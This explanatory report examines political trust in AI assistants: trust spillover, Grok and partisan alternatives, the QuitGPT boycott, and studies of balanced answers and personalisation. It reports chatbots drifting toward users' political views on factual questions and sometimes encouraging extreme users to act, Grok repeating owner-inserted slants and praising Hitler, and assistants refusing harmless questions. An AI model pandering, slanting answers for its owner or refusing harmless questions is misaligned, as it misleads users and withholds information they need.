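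| Type of trust | Trust in government | DeepSeek | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Lower | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Competence | Higher | 3.81 | 3.62 |
| Emotional | Lower | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| Emotional | Higher | 3.68 | 3.25 |

People who trusted the government more also trusted both assistants more. They rated DeepSeek 0.45 higher on competence and ChatGPT 0.24 higher. About half of the difference for DeepSeek may therefore reflect a general tendency to trust, since ChatGPT, a foreign rival, was also rated higher. On emotional trust, they rated DeepSeek 0.48 higher but ChatGPT only 0.14 higher, so most of the higher rating for the Chinese assistant was specific to it.

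People with little trust in the government rated ChatGPT and DeepSeek almost equally, although the researchers had suggested they might prefer ChatGPT because it seemed more independent. But these people were not very distrustful. Average trust in government was 3.67 out of 5, so one standard deviation below it was 2.90, close to the neutral midpoint. The survey therefore provides little evidence about people who think the state controls DeepSeek and resent that control.

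The study also can't establish which kind of trust came first. Its questions about government included whether the government could handle the challenges of AI and whether the officials responsible were trustworthy, so someone impressed by DeepSeek might have given the government some of the credit. Most participants were young, and anyone in China who uses ChatGPT has to get around restrictions on access, so the ChatGPT users may be unusual in other ways.

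In the United States, most of the popular assistants are American, so nationality can't divide users in the same way. A company's ties to a party might divide them instead, which would fit OpenAI's better reputation among Republicans.

### When an assistant helps a distrusted source

An assistant could also make people more willing to listen to an institution they distrust. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested this with ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel, that a separate group of conservatives had found least trustworthy. They had one of OpenAI's models rewrite the headlines.

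In the first experiment, the model could only replace emotional words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism". This had no detectable effect on 176 conservatives. In the second, the model could rephrase whole sentences in a style that conservatives might find fairer. For example, it changed "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" to "Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination". On a seven-point scale, trust in the headlines rose by 0.37 among conservatives and 0.16 among liberals.

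Across both parties, trust rose more among people who had less trust in the media. The gain was 0.36 for those one standard deviation below average in media trust and 0.17 for those one standard deviation above. People who distrust an institution can therefore still respond to some of what it publishes.

However, the new headlines may have been easier to trust partly because they made different claims. When a separate group of conservatives compared the original and rephrased versions, they said a factual claim had changed in 38% of their judgements. In the Civil Rights Act example, the new text under the headline credited the White House with wanting to simplify hiring rules, which the original had not mentioned. A news organisation could reasonably complain that the model had softened its argument.

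Feroz and Kunst measured trust in the headlines, not in MSNBC, so it is unclear whether readers would think better of the channel afterwards. Participants also didn't know that a model had rewritten the headlines. A conservative who thinks ChatGPT is captured might reject the same headline if she knew ChatGPT had rewritten it, and a liberal might suspect censorship.

The models also predicted the effects of their own edits poorly. When the researchers had the same model simulate the conservative participants, it predicted a clear gain from changing single words, but real people showed none. For the rephrased headlines, it predicted a gain of 0.54, about 50% larger than the real gain. Developers will have to test an assistant with people to learn whether it can help a distrusted institution.

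### How to separate the two directions

Unlike a single survey, a panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, can at least show which kind of trust tends to change first. Let *A* be a person's trust in an assistant and *I* their trust in an institution, with the numbers marking two rounds of the survey. Researchers could estimate

*I*₂ = *a* + *b* × *I*₁ + *c* × *A*₁

*A*₂ = *d* + *e* × *A*₁ + *f* × *I*₁

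If distrust spreads from the assistant to the institution, *c* should be positive, and if it spreads from the institution to the assistant, *f* should be positive. It could also spread in both directions. Several rounds would be better than two, because researchers could then compare each person with their own usual level of trust and avoid mistaking a generally suspicious person for one whose suspicion is spreading.

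Even then, a politician's speech could lower both kinds of trust. Events that mainly affect one of them provide a better test. A scandal like the one over Gemini's image tool first affects trust in an assistant, so researchers can see whether trust in institutions falls afterwards. They can also test the reverse after a change of president, which first affects trust in government. This second test is imperfect because technology executives may court the new president and so change their assistants' reputations.

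The survey would also need a comparison group. Suppose that after a dispute over America.gov's answers, trust in the agency that runs Medicare falls by six points among people who use the site and by four among similar people who don't. News coverage and general politics could account for the four points that both groups lost, leaving two that might come from using the assistant. A question about an agency unrelated to the site would show whether the site's users were losing trust in government generally.

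An experiment could settle the question of cause more firmly, but it would have to be large. Researchers could repeat the Leiden warning and then ask about OpenAI, an agency that uses ChatGPT, a similar agency that doesn't, and a body whose data ChatGPT quotes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of *d* standard deviations, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people. For a fall of 0.15, roughly what Zhang found for scientists, that is about 700 people per group, and the *Nature* experiment had about 770 Trump supporters in each. For a fall of 0.05, it is nearly 6,300. Asking the same questions before the warning would help. If the earlier answers had a correlation of 0.8 with the later ones, the number needed would drop by 64%, to about 2,300 per group. A second survey a month later would show whether any damage lasted.

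The best opportunity for a panel survey may come in early 2027, when America.gov starts handling applications. Researchers would have to start surveying people now to measure trust before then.

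## Who leaves for "unfiltered" or rival models

People who think ChatGPT serves their political opponents can switch to an assistant marketed as better. Conservatives have had Grok as an option since xAI launched it in 2023. In February 2026, critics of Trump organised a boycott of ChatGPT called QuitGPT. App data, card payments and surveys give a fair idea of how many people moved, but much less evidence of why.

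### What the alternatives promise

Musk markets Grok as the most "based" chatbot, meaning the one least compromised by liberal dogma, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* explains. xAI also claims that Grok is politically neutral. The company built Grok into X, Musk's social network. In February 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, according to The Financial Express' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share* (2026).

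Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search are more openly partisan. Truth Search runs on technology from the AI search company Perplexity, as researcher Renée DiResta explains in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*. Neither network seems to publish user numbers.

Venice, run by Venice.ai, appeals to people who want privacy and fewer refusals. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that it offers 144 models. They include mainstream models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as some that Venice sells as uncensored, so a customer who leaves OpenAI's website for Venice may still be using an OpenAI model. People can also download models whose restrictions someone has removed. Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs counted 3,471 of these and 8,164 repackaged copies on one large sharing site, but these are numbers of published files, not users.

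Grokipedia is Musk's rival to Wikipedia, written by Grok's technology. Musk said he wanted to "purge out the propaganda" from Wikipedia. Grokipedia opened in late 2025 with 855,279 articles and no human editors, and readers who find a mistake can only send the chatbot a suggestion. The article count doesn't measure readership, but DiResta thinks the contest over reference works matters anyway, because search engines and AI assistants draw on them.

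### How many people use them

In a February 2026 survey, 44% of American adults said they used ChatGPT at least sometimes, compared with 24% for Gemini, 8% for Grok and 6% for Claude (Pew Research Center, *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots*, 2026).

About two weeks later, the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos asked 2,021 adults which AI services they had used in the past week. Ipsos (2026) reports 31% for ChatGPT, 5% for Grok and 3% for Claude. Only 1% paid for Grok themselves. The list didn't include Arya, Truth Search or Venice, but 2% had used any "other" service, which is a rough ceiling for the three combined unless some people use Truth Search without thinking of it as AI.

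News stories have put Grok's share much higher. A Reuters report carried by the Financial Express gave it 17.8% of the US market in January 2026, up from 1.9% a year earlier. The figures came from the research firm Apptopia, which gave ChatGPT 52.9% and Gemini 29.4%. The three shares add up to 100.1%, so Apptopia seems to have counted only those products and left out Copilot, Meta AI and Claude. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) uses a wider base, the daily users of seven mobile apps, and puts Grok at 15.3% in February and 13.5% in March.

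The survey figures look different after the same treatment. If ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were the whole market, Grok's share of weekly use would be

5 / (31 + 21 + 5) = 9%

So leaving out non-users and other products nearly doubles Grok's apparent size. The rest of the gap probably comes from counting daily use of phone apps. People who like Grok may open it more often, and counting only app use misses much of Gemini's audience. In the Ipsos survey, only 39% of Gemini's users had used its app or website, while 47% had seen its answers in Google Search.

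Grok had around 3% of website visits, according to Similarweb data that The Decoder reported. That figure may understate its use, as many people may reach it through X or a phone.

| Figure for Grok | What it counts | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Adults who pay for it themselves | Ipsos, March 2026 |
| 3% | Visits to chatbot websites | The Decoder, about April 2026 |
| 5% | Adults who used it in the past week | Ipsos, March 2026 |
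| 8% | Adults who ever use it | Pew Research Center, February 2026 |
| 13.5% | Daily users of seven mobile apps | Apptopia, March 2026 |
| 17.8% | Apparently, users of three chatbots | The Financial Express, January 2026 |

None of these sources divides Grok's users by party, though Pew Research Center's *Men are more likely than women to report using Gemini* (2026) gives figures by sex, with 11% of men and 4% of women using Grok. Pew's other figures do limit how many Republicans can have moved to Grok. Republicans, including leaners, make up 45% of Gottfried and colleagues' weighted sample. If every Grok user were a Republican, 8 / 45, or about 18%, of Republicans would use it. Since 49% of Republicans use some chatbot, at least 31% must use one without using Grok. That is nearly two-thirds of Republican chatbot users, and the real share is certainly higher because some Grok users are not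 Republicans.

People can also use Grok without leaving ChatGPT. The weekly figures in the Ipsos survey add up to 85%, but only about half of adults had used any service, so the average user had tried about 1.7 of them. The overlap is greater among technology enthusiasts. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) found in *Beyond Benchmarks* that 82% of their respondents used at least two assistants. A conservative might ask Grok about immigration and ChatGPT about her tax return, and she would appear twice in market-share figures.

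### Whether the products match the promise

The New York Times examined how xAI's changes shifted Grok's answers between May and July 2025. Reporters used 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They recreated older versions of Grok by giving the model the system prompts xAI had used on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

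The Times tested Grok with different versions of xAI's instructions, asking whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the May instructions, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. In June it told an X user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, which several studies support, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". By 6 July xAI had told it to be "politically incorrect", and with those instructions it associated the left with more violent incidents in the Times's test.

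By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on the government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). xAI therefore did not achieve a uniform shift to the right, if it wanted one.

The instructions also had worse side effects. In early July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the "politically incorrect" line. In May, an employee acting alone had added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to the prompt, and Grok repeated it in public until xAI removed the warning. Later in July, when a user asked Grok to name a side in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it looked up Musk's posts before replying. Agence France-Presse, in a report carried by SpaceDaily,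 found that Grok did this for only some questions.

xAI sold businesses a version without these instructions, and its answers to the 41 questions were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This suggests that the prompts produced most of the slant on X. It is also stronger evidence of actual capture than the single answer about threats to Western civilisation, because many answers moved Musk's way. A conservative might reply that he was correcting an existing lean, and the test can't settle whether the new answers were fairer.

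Brookings' autumn 2025 test of seven assistants also covered Arya and Truth Search. The researchers asked each quiz question three times in fresh chats, pressed up to five times if the assistant refused, and used its most common answer. Gemini refused throughout and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused often, but most of the others answered after being pressed once or twice.

Arya scored as the most conservative model on both quizzes. Asked to rate the parties from 0 to 100, it gave Republicans 70 and Democrats 20, while nearly all the others refused or gave both 50. But on 42.5% of the questions, it did not give the same answer all three times. In the Washington Post's later test, half of its answers contained only left-leaning arguments. Gab may have trained it to pick conservative options on a quiz without changing how it argues. The model may also have changed between the tests.

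Brookings found that Truth Search's conservative links were often irrelevant. For a question about public broadcasting, they included articles about Trump at the United Nations and about the Chinese Communist Party. When DiResta asked whether the 2020 election had been stolen, Truth Search answered no. She thinks this was because the Fox News articles it relied on stated that the election had not been stolen.

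Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia mainly on controversial topics. DiResta cites an analysis by Hal Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech, who found that Grokipedia had copied or lightly paraphrased most of its text from Wikipedia. But 85.3% of its pages on controversial topics cited sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, compared with 53% of Wikipedia's pages. Nearly 22% cited blacklisted sources, compared with 2% of Wikipedia's.

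Those ratings come from Wikipedia's editors, whose judgement Grokipedia's supporters dispute, so the percentages won't persuade those supporters. Some individual sources are harder to defend, such as Stormfront, a white nationalist forum that Grokipedia cited 42 times. Grokipedia also published the claim that DiResta's research team had censored 22 million tweets, which she denies, and took about two weeks to correct it after she complained. She is a critic of Musk with a personal grievance, but the example shows how little a reader can do about an error.

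"Unfiltered" is a poor description of these products, because someone still chooses their instructions or sources. Users who switch get someone else's choices, and sometimes get answers much like the ones they were trying to escape.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

The QuitGPT boycott spread on Reddit and Instagram in early February 2026. It began in response to Greg Brockman's $25 million gift to MAGA Inc., which Everything-PR says made him the group's largest donor of 2025. Reporters then revealed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using a GPT-4-based tool in hiring and screening. The actor Mark Ruffalo publicised the boycott, and organisers described a $20 monthly subscription as an indirect political contribution, according to Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT*.

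Resist and Unsubscribe, an allied campaign, told supporters that "Chat GPT is Trump's biggest tech donor". The money was Brockman's own, and the slogan shows how easily people can attribute an executive's politics to the product.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon then gave the boycott a much larger audience. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon but barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon demanded unrestricted access. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) recounts that officials threatened to call Anthropic a "supply chain risk" if it refused. That label would end its federal contracts and bar other government suppliers from working with it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that he could not agree "in good conscience".

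Anthropic lost the contract on Friday 27 February. Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company" and told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified network.

Accounts of that deal differ. According to Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, QuitGPT said OpenAI had agreed to "any lawful purpose", including killer robots and mass surveillance. But Axios reported in *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* that the Pentagon had accepted limits similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy". The Pentagon did apply the supply-chain label to Anthropic, and the two were still in a legal dispute over it in April, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

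On Saturday 28 February, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, up from 124th a month earlier. Support also came from outside the left. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a fellow of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute praised Anthropic for standing up to the government. People who left ChatGPT that weekend might have believed it had been captured and served Trump, or they might have objected to military AI under any president, which doesn't require a belief in capture.

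### Pledges and measured departures

In February, QuitGPT claimed on its website that it had 700,000 pledges to cancel ChatGPT. In early March it claimed that more than 1.5 million people had "taken action", which included sharing a message or signing up on its site. Nobody has verified either number, and Everything-PR still reported 700,000 pledges in June.

Even if everyone kept the pledge, OpenAI would hardly notice the money. ChatGPT had about 35 million individual subscribers and 900 million weekly users, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. The pledges would amount to 2% of those subscribers. At $20 a month, the lost revenue would be

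700,000 × $20 × 12 = $168 million a year

which is less than 1% of the more than $20 billion a year that OpenAI was earning in late 2025.

Some users did leave, but the most quoted figures exaggerate how many. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated a 295% rise in US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app on that Saturday, to almost four times the previous day's level. Lee doesn't say how many people removed the app, so the total could still be small. The number of Americans using the app fell 13% that day but was down only 2% from the previous week, so much of the drop may have been an ordinary weekend dip.

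One-star reviews rose by 775%, but this is a better measure of anger than of departures, since people can leave a bad review and keep the app. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times larger than Claude's. The Ipsos survey began three days after Claude reached the top of the app store, yet it found that more people had used Grok (5%) than Claude (3%) in the past week. Download charts rank apps by new downloads, so an app with few existing users can reach the top.

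The effect lasted longer than a weekend, though. Claude's share of daily users across the seven apps in Apptopia's data rose from about 4% in February to 10% in March. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) also reports a rise for Claude, based on the visits that chatbots send to other websites.

| Share of chatbot referrals worldwide | January 2026 | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
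| Claude | 0.92% | 1.37% | 2.91% | 2.66% |
| ChatGPT | 80.5% | 79.98% | 78.16% | 76.85% |

Claude's share rose from an average of 1.37% in February to a peak of 3.6% in the third week of March. It was 2.66% in April, so it had kept 58% of the gain. Some of the people who arrived in protest therefore seem to have stayed, although referrals measure clicks rather than people, and heavy users may account for many of those clicks. Statcounter can't track Grok this way because Grok doesn't identify itself when it sends a visitor to a website.

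Removals of the ChatGPT app were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April, according to Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). Growth in the number of users can't explain the fivefold rise in March, because Pew found that the share of adults using ChatGPT grew only from 34% to 44% over roughly the same year.

ChatGPT's longer decline is harder to attribute to the boycott. Its share of daily users in Apptopia's data fell for the fourth month in a row in March, and the first of those falls came before QuitGPT existed. Gemini, which was not involved in the Pentagon dispute, gained more share of referrals than Claude over the year in Statcounter's data.

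### How much of the switching is political

People often leave AI services for reasons unrelated to politics. Mark Egan of Harvard Business School and three colleagues studied American card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI up to April 2026. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 2.9% of the 82 million consumers in their main sample paid for at least one service. Only 20% to 45% of a provider's customers were still paying a year later, so at least 55% had left. By comparison, 2% would have left if every QuitGPT pledge had come from a subscriber who kept it. The comparison is rough because the payments cover only the United States and the pledges may not.

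Customers in the card data switched services more often around major model releases, and the researchers estimated that they were very sensitive to price. Lisa (2026) reports in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* that the researchers also found that people increasingly treat the services as close substitutes. If the products are nearly interchangeable, a company has trouble keeping customers offended by its politics, because they can easily leave.

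Claude's rise had non-political causes too. In February Anthropic released new models and moved several paid features to its free tier, and it had recently started letting users import memories from another assistant. Some developers left ChatGPT because they found GPT-5.2 long-winded and moralising. The number of Americans paying for Claude grew by about 75% between January and June, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026), and the boycott can't easily account for growth that continued for months afterwards. But politics, or at least ethics, was probably the main cause of the jump in ChatGPT removals on the day after the Pentagon deal, which no model release explains.

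The evidence of political motives is weaker for Grok. Awan and colleagues asked users how much nine factors had mattered in choosing each assistant. Grok's users rated its policy on content and censorship highest, at an average of 3.69 out of 5, and no other assistant scored higher on that factor. Only 26 people rated Grok, mostly from technology forums, so the average could be off by about half a point. The question also didn't separate political restrictions from other kinds. When people described their frustrations in their own words, 22% complained of inaccuracy and 15% of censorship, where the examples were needless refusals and blocked creative writing.

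Some of Grok's appeal is sexual. In January 2026 users posted large numbers of near-nude images on X of real people, including minors, that Grok had made without their consent, and regulators opened investigations. Grok's share on Apptopia's narrower count rose from 14% to 17.8% that month. The timing doesn't prove that the images attracted users, and the analyst Nate Elliott thought promotion on X was the biggest reason for the growth. X puts Grok in its navigation bar and includes premium access in some subscriptions, so people who get Grok with an X account may never have decided to leave another assistant.

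The way people use Grok also doesn't fit well with the idea that they are leaving other assistants over political bias. In Morning Consult's *Grok's Awareness Is Rising Fast, But Conversion Is Not* (2026), a market research memo from May, people associated Grok most distinctively with chatting when bored and planning trips. It had lost an earlier advantage in researching topics, a use that would matter to someone looking for trustworthy answers. Since January, use had fallen by seven points among people with household incomes above $100,000 and risen by three among those below $50,000.

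Grok also loses some of the people who try it. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* reports on YouGov's tracking of satisfaction in Britain from March to July 2026. Among current and former users, Claude scored 56.2, Gemini 46.5 and ChatGPT 46.0, with Grok near the bottom. Grok's former users gave it −4.7, while its current users were content and scored it 62.4 points higher, at about 58. British users may care less about American politics than Americans do, and we can't tell from the scores why former users were dissatisfied.

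Politics seems to cause a small part of ordinary switching between assistants and most of one unusual surge. The clearest case so far of users leaving for political reasons involved opponents of Trump and of military AI, although conservatives have complained about assistants for longer and have more products designed for them. One reason may be that the boycotters could switch to Claude, which was as capable as ChatGPT, while a conservative who leaves for Arya has to accept an assistant that sometimes scrambles its words. The low rate of departures among conservatives is therefore weak evidence that they trust the mainstream assistants.

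The surveys may also miss people who gave up assistants or never started. About half of American adults don't use chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues asked them about five possible reasons, and six in ten called lack of interest a major one, followed by worries about privacy and accuracy. The list did not include political bias, so someone who stays away because she thinks progressives control the answers would probably have chosen "accuracy". Pew could check this by adding political bias as a sixth reason.

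## How to choose an answering policy for contested topics

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether the country should tax carbon emissions. The assistant could decline to answer, give a balanced answer, state only the relevant evidence, adapt its answer to the user's politics, or openly take a side. Developers choose between these five policies when they write a behaviour document and train a model to follow it, though a model can also drift into a policy that nobody chose. The best evidence concerns balanced answers and comes from a study at the University of California, Berkeley, in which thousands of Americans judged replies to questions like this one.

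### Why no policy is perfectly neutral

A developer can't avoid choosing an answering policy by making its assistant neutral, because full neutrality is impossible, as Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025). The midpoint between left and right is a political position, which moderates hold. Staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger. Deciding to hear every side rests on values such as tolerance. Models also vary from reply to reply, so a model that is neutral on average can still favor one side in a single answer.

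Even so, some answers are more biased than others. Fisher and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees. They think developers should still pursue it, because it respects people's freedom to make up their own minds and guards against manipulation. They describe eight ways to approximate neutrality and judge each on five qualities. The table shows the five approaches closest to the policies above.

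| Approach | Useful | Safe | Clear | Fair to all views | Leaves the user in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reply without answering the question | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Present all reasonable views | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mirror the user's bias | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give a biased answer and label it | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

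These are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and some are debatable. But no approach has all five qualities, so a developer has to decide which to give up.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and thought neutrality of effect was impossible. The distinction is useful for dealing with perceived capture because outsiders can check a procedure, for instance with paired requests like those in Anthropic's test. A suspicious user can't see a developer's aims, and no developer can ensure that its assistant helps every party equally. A developer can therefore show that it kept a promise to treat paired requests equally, which it could never do with a promise to be neutral.

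### Declining, or giving only the evidence

If an assistant declines to discuss carbon taxes, nobody can quote its opinion on them. Users also understand a refusal immediately. But refusals frustrate people, especially when the question was harmless, and can withhold information they need. Fisher and colleagues give the example of members of a minority trying to learn their rights.

A refusal can also express a preference. An assistant that readily criticises one party's leader but won't criticise the other's is slanted, even if each refusal looks like caution. McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that OpenAI made a similar point about an earlier edition of its Model Spec, describing refusal to discuss a topic as a form of agenda. To detect this slant, a developer can compare refusal rates for matching requests from each side. Sometimes the public notices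 first, as with America.gov's replies about the 2020 election.

An assistant that states only the evidence gives people something to reason with and leaves the judgement to them. This works well for a question such as whether inflation under Biden was the worst ever, but less well for a carbon tax, because evidence can't settle how much people should pay now to protect later generations.

The assistant also has to choose which facts to give. Fisher and colleagues imagine a user who asks what share of a budget should go to schools and learns that the current share is 30%. The user could take even a correct figure as a recommendation. When this policy fails, people will probably accept each sentence as accurate but think the answer favors one side, or complain that it didn't address their question. The Berkeley researchers did not test this policy separately.

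### How the Berkeley study measured approval

A mediator stays neutral in a conflict so that both sides will keep trusting the process. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) say they think at least some widely used assistants should aim for the same kind of trust. Researchers can measure it by asking people on each side what they think of an answer.

The researchers chose 20 American issues that depend mainly on values, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each issue they collected 10 questions, nearly all from lightly edited Reddit posts. Two were neutral, and the others leaned mildly or strongly to one side. One question was "Why isn't affirmative action racist?"

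Each of the 200 questions received eight answers of up to about 150 words. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer in favour of the policy, one against it and one balanced answer. The balanced answer gave each side a paragraph of the same length and ended with the trade-offs. Each side came first in half of the balanced answers.

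The 7,434 participants each stated their own position on four issues and read one answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. For each answer, they then rated their agreement with seven statements, giving 208,152 ratings in total. The main statement was "I approve of this AI response". Strong disagreement counted as 0 and strong agreement as 1.

Stray and colleagues grouped people by their position on each issue, not by party. Most participants held both liberal and conservative positions, so the same person could be grouped with conservatives on the death penalty and with liberals on unions. The table gives average approval across the 20 issues.

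| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

### Finding the answer with maximum equal approval

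The researchers call their target maximum equal approval. They first discard every answer for which another answer gets more approval from one side and at least as much from the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. From these, they choose the answer with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

In symbols, let *s*₁(*x*, *y*) and *s*₂(*x*, *y*) be the two sides' approval of answer *y* to question *x*, and let *P*(*x*) be the Pareto frontier. The chosen answer is the *y* in *P*(*x*) that minimises

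| *s*₁(*x*, *y*) − *s*₂(*x*, *y*) |

The average scores can illustrate the method, although the researchers applied it to each issue separately. The balanced answer beats Grok's default with both sides. It also beats Gemini's, because it does better with conservatives and equally well with liberals. Claude's default beats Llama's in a similar way. That leaves five answers with these gaps:

- GPT arguing the conservative side: 0.74 − 0.48 = 0.26
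- GPT balanced: 0.69 − 0.68 = 0.01
- Claude default: 0.70 − 0.64 = 0.06
- GPT default: 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12
- GPT arguing the liberal side: 0.75 − 0.47 = 0.28

The balanced answer wins. Its gap was as small as that of Grok's default, but both sides liked it more. Without the first step, the method could select an answer that everyone disliked equally.

The balanced answer won on 12 of the 20 issues. The default answers from GPT and Gemini won on three each, and Claude's won on two. This fits the earlier finding that people saw less slant in models instructed to be neutral.

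The scores also suggest that if OpenAI replaced GPT's default answers with balanced ones, approval would rise by 0.08 among conservatives and fall by only 0.03 among liberals.

### Where balance costs the most

People approve most of answers that argue their own side, so a balanced assistant could lose users to a partisan one. But the drop in approval was small on average, about 8% for both conservatives and liberals. Conservatives' approval fell from 0.74 for an answer on their side to 0.68 for a balanced one, and liberals' fell from 0.75 to 0.69. When participants judged whether the answer was fair, the drop was 2% or less. Many apparently preferred agreement but could still recognise a fair answer.

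The loss was much larger on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on moving money from the police to social services. Because the balanced answers gave both sides equal space, Stray and colleagues conclude that people disapproved of including the other side at all. Someone who thinks abortion is killing, for example, may not want to read a fair summary of the case for it. Both sides were easier to satisfy on hate speech and school vouchers, where the best answers scored 0.70 with each.

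Some participants complained of false balance, which means treating a weak or harmful position as the equal of a sound one. An opponent of school vouchers wrote, "There are not two sides of this coin". Such complaints were rare. Only 4% of participants' evaluations of balanced answers were very negative, and about 10% of the comments on those mentioned false balance. That is roughly 1 evaluation in 250. An AI model classified the comments, so the figure is approximate.

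About 16% of the same comments expressed distrust of AI itself, including its safety, neutrality or ownership. Better wording is unlikely to reassure these commenters. The ratings were also blind, so they don't measure any effect of the developer's name.

Other limits affect how far a developer can rely on the scores. Participants judged answers to someone else's question, and a person who has just typed an angry question may be harder to please. The study gives this some support, because approval was lower when the question was emotionally or politically charged. Each type of answer on each issue received about 186 evaluations, or 93 per side if the sides were equal in size, so small differences on a single issue could be chance.

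The developer also has to decide which positions get a paragraph. Stray and colleagues assumed two sides per issue but suggest a rule for future work. If an answer has room for *k* positions and the population has *n* people, the answer should represent the view of any like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people. With room for three positions, a group would need at least a third of the population. The developer could cite this rule if accused of picking the sides to suit itself, but the rule would leave out small communities, including some of the most distrustful.

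A more serious concern is that people can approve of a wrong answer. Stray and colleagues expect each side to object to misleading arguments from the other, which would favour accurate answers, but they haven't tested this. If one side believes something false, an answer that avoids the subject might score better than one that corrects the mistake.

### Answers that change with the user

An adaptive assistant might give progressives a progressive answer and conservatives a conservative one. Fisher and colleagues call this reflective neutrality, after the way a therapist stays neutral by repeating a patient's thought. It gives users what they seem to want and doesn't impose one company's slant on everyone. Judging by the Berkeley scores, people would also like these answers slightly more than balanced ones.

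*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that ChatGPT already adapts its answers a little to the user. In the last four days before the November 2026 midterms, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent election questions through each person's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Participants told the researchers their politics, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT, which could only have inferred it from earlier conversations.

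Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Because ChatGPT's answers vary even without memory, the researchers used the difference between two answers with memory off as a baseline. The difference between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 standard deviations larger than this baseline, or about 0.1 points on the judges' scale.

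With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. If the shift is the same for both parties, memory moves a Democrat's and a Republican's answers 0.20 standard deviations further apart, or about 0.17 points on the judges' scale. This effect is small, and the results are preliminary. AI judges can misread slant, but a constant bias in the judges would affect answers with and without memory equally, so it couldn't explain the shift.

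Users would have trouble noticing the change. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone either, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasise.

*AI Pandering* (2026) reports more adaptation in longer conversations with ChatGPT and Grok. The researchers had AI-powered characters with different political outlooks discuss immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with the chatbots. The characters never stated their ideology, but in 60% to 90% of conversations the chatbot moved towards the character's initial view. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to different characters and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect appeared quickly and was strongest with extreme characters, whom the chatbots sometimes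 encouraged to take real-world action.

The audits probably reached different results because they used different methods. In the Princeton audit, each account sent single questions, and any clues to the user's politics were in old chats. The invented characters in *AI Pandering* revealed their views as they talked, and may have been more single-minded than most real people. But the findings of *AI Pandering* are more worrying in one respect, because they involve vaccine safety and election integrity, which are largely factual matters.

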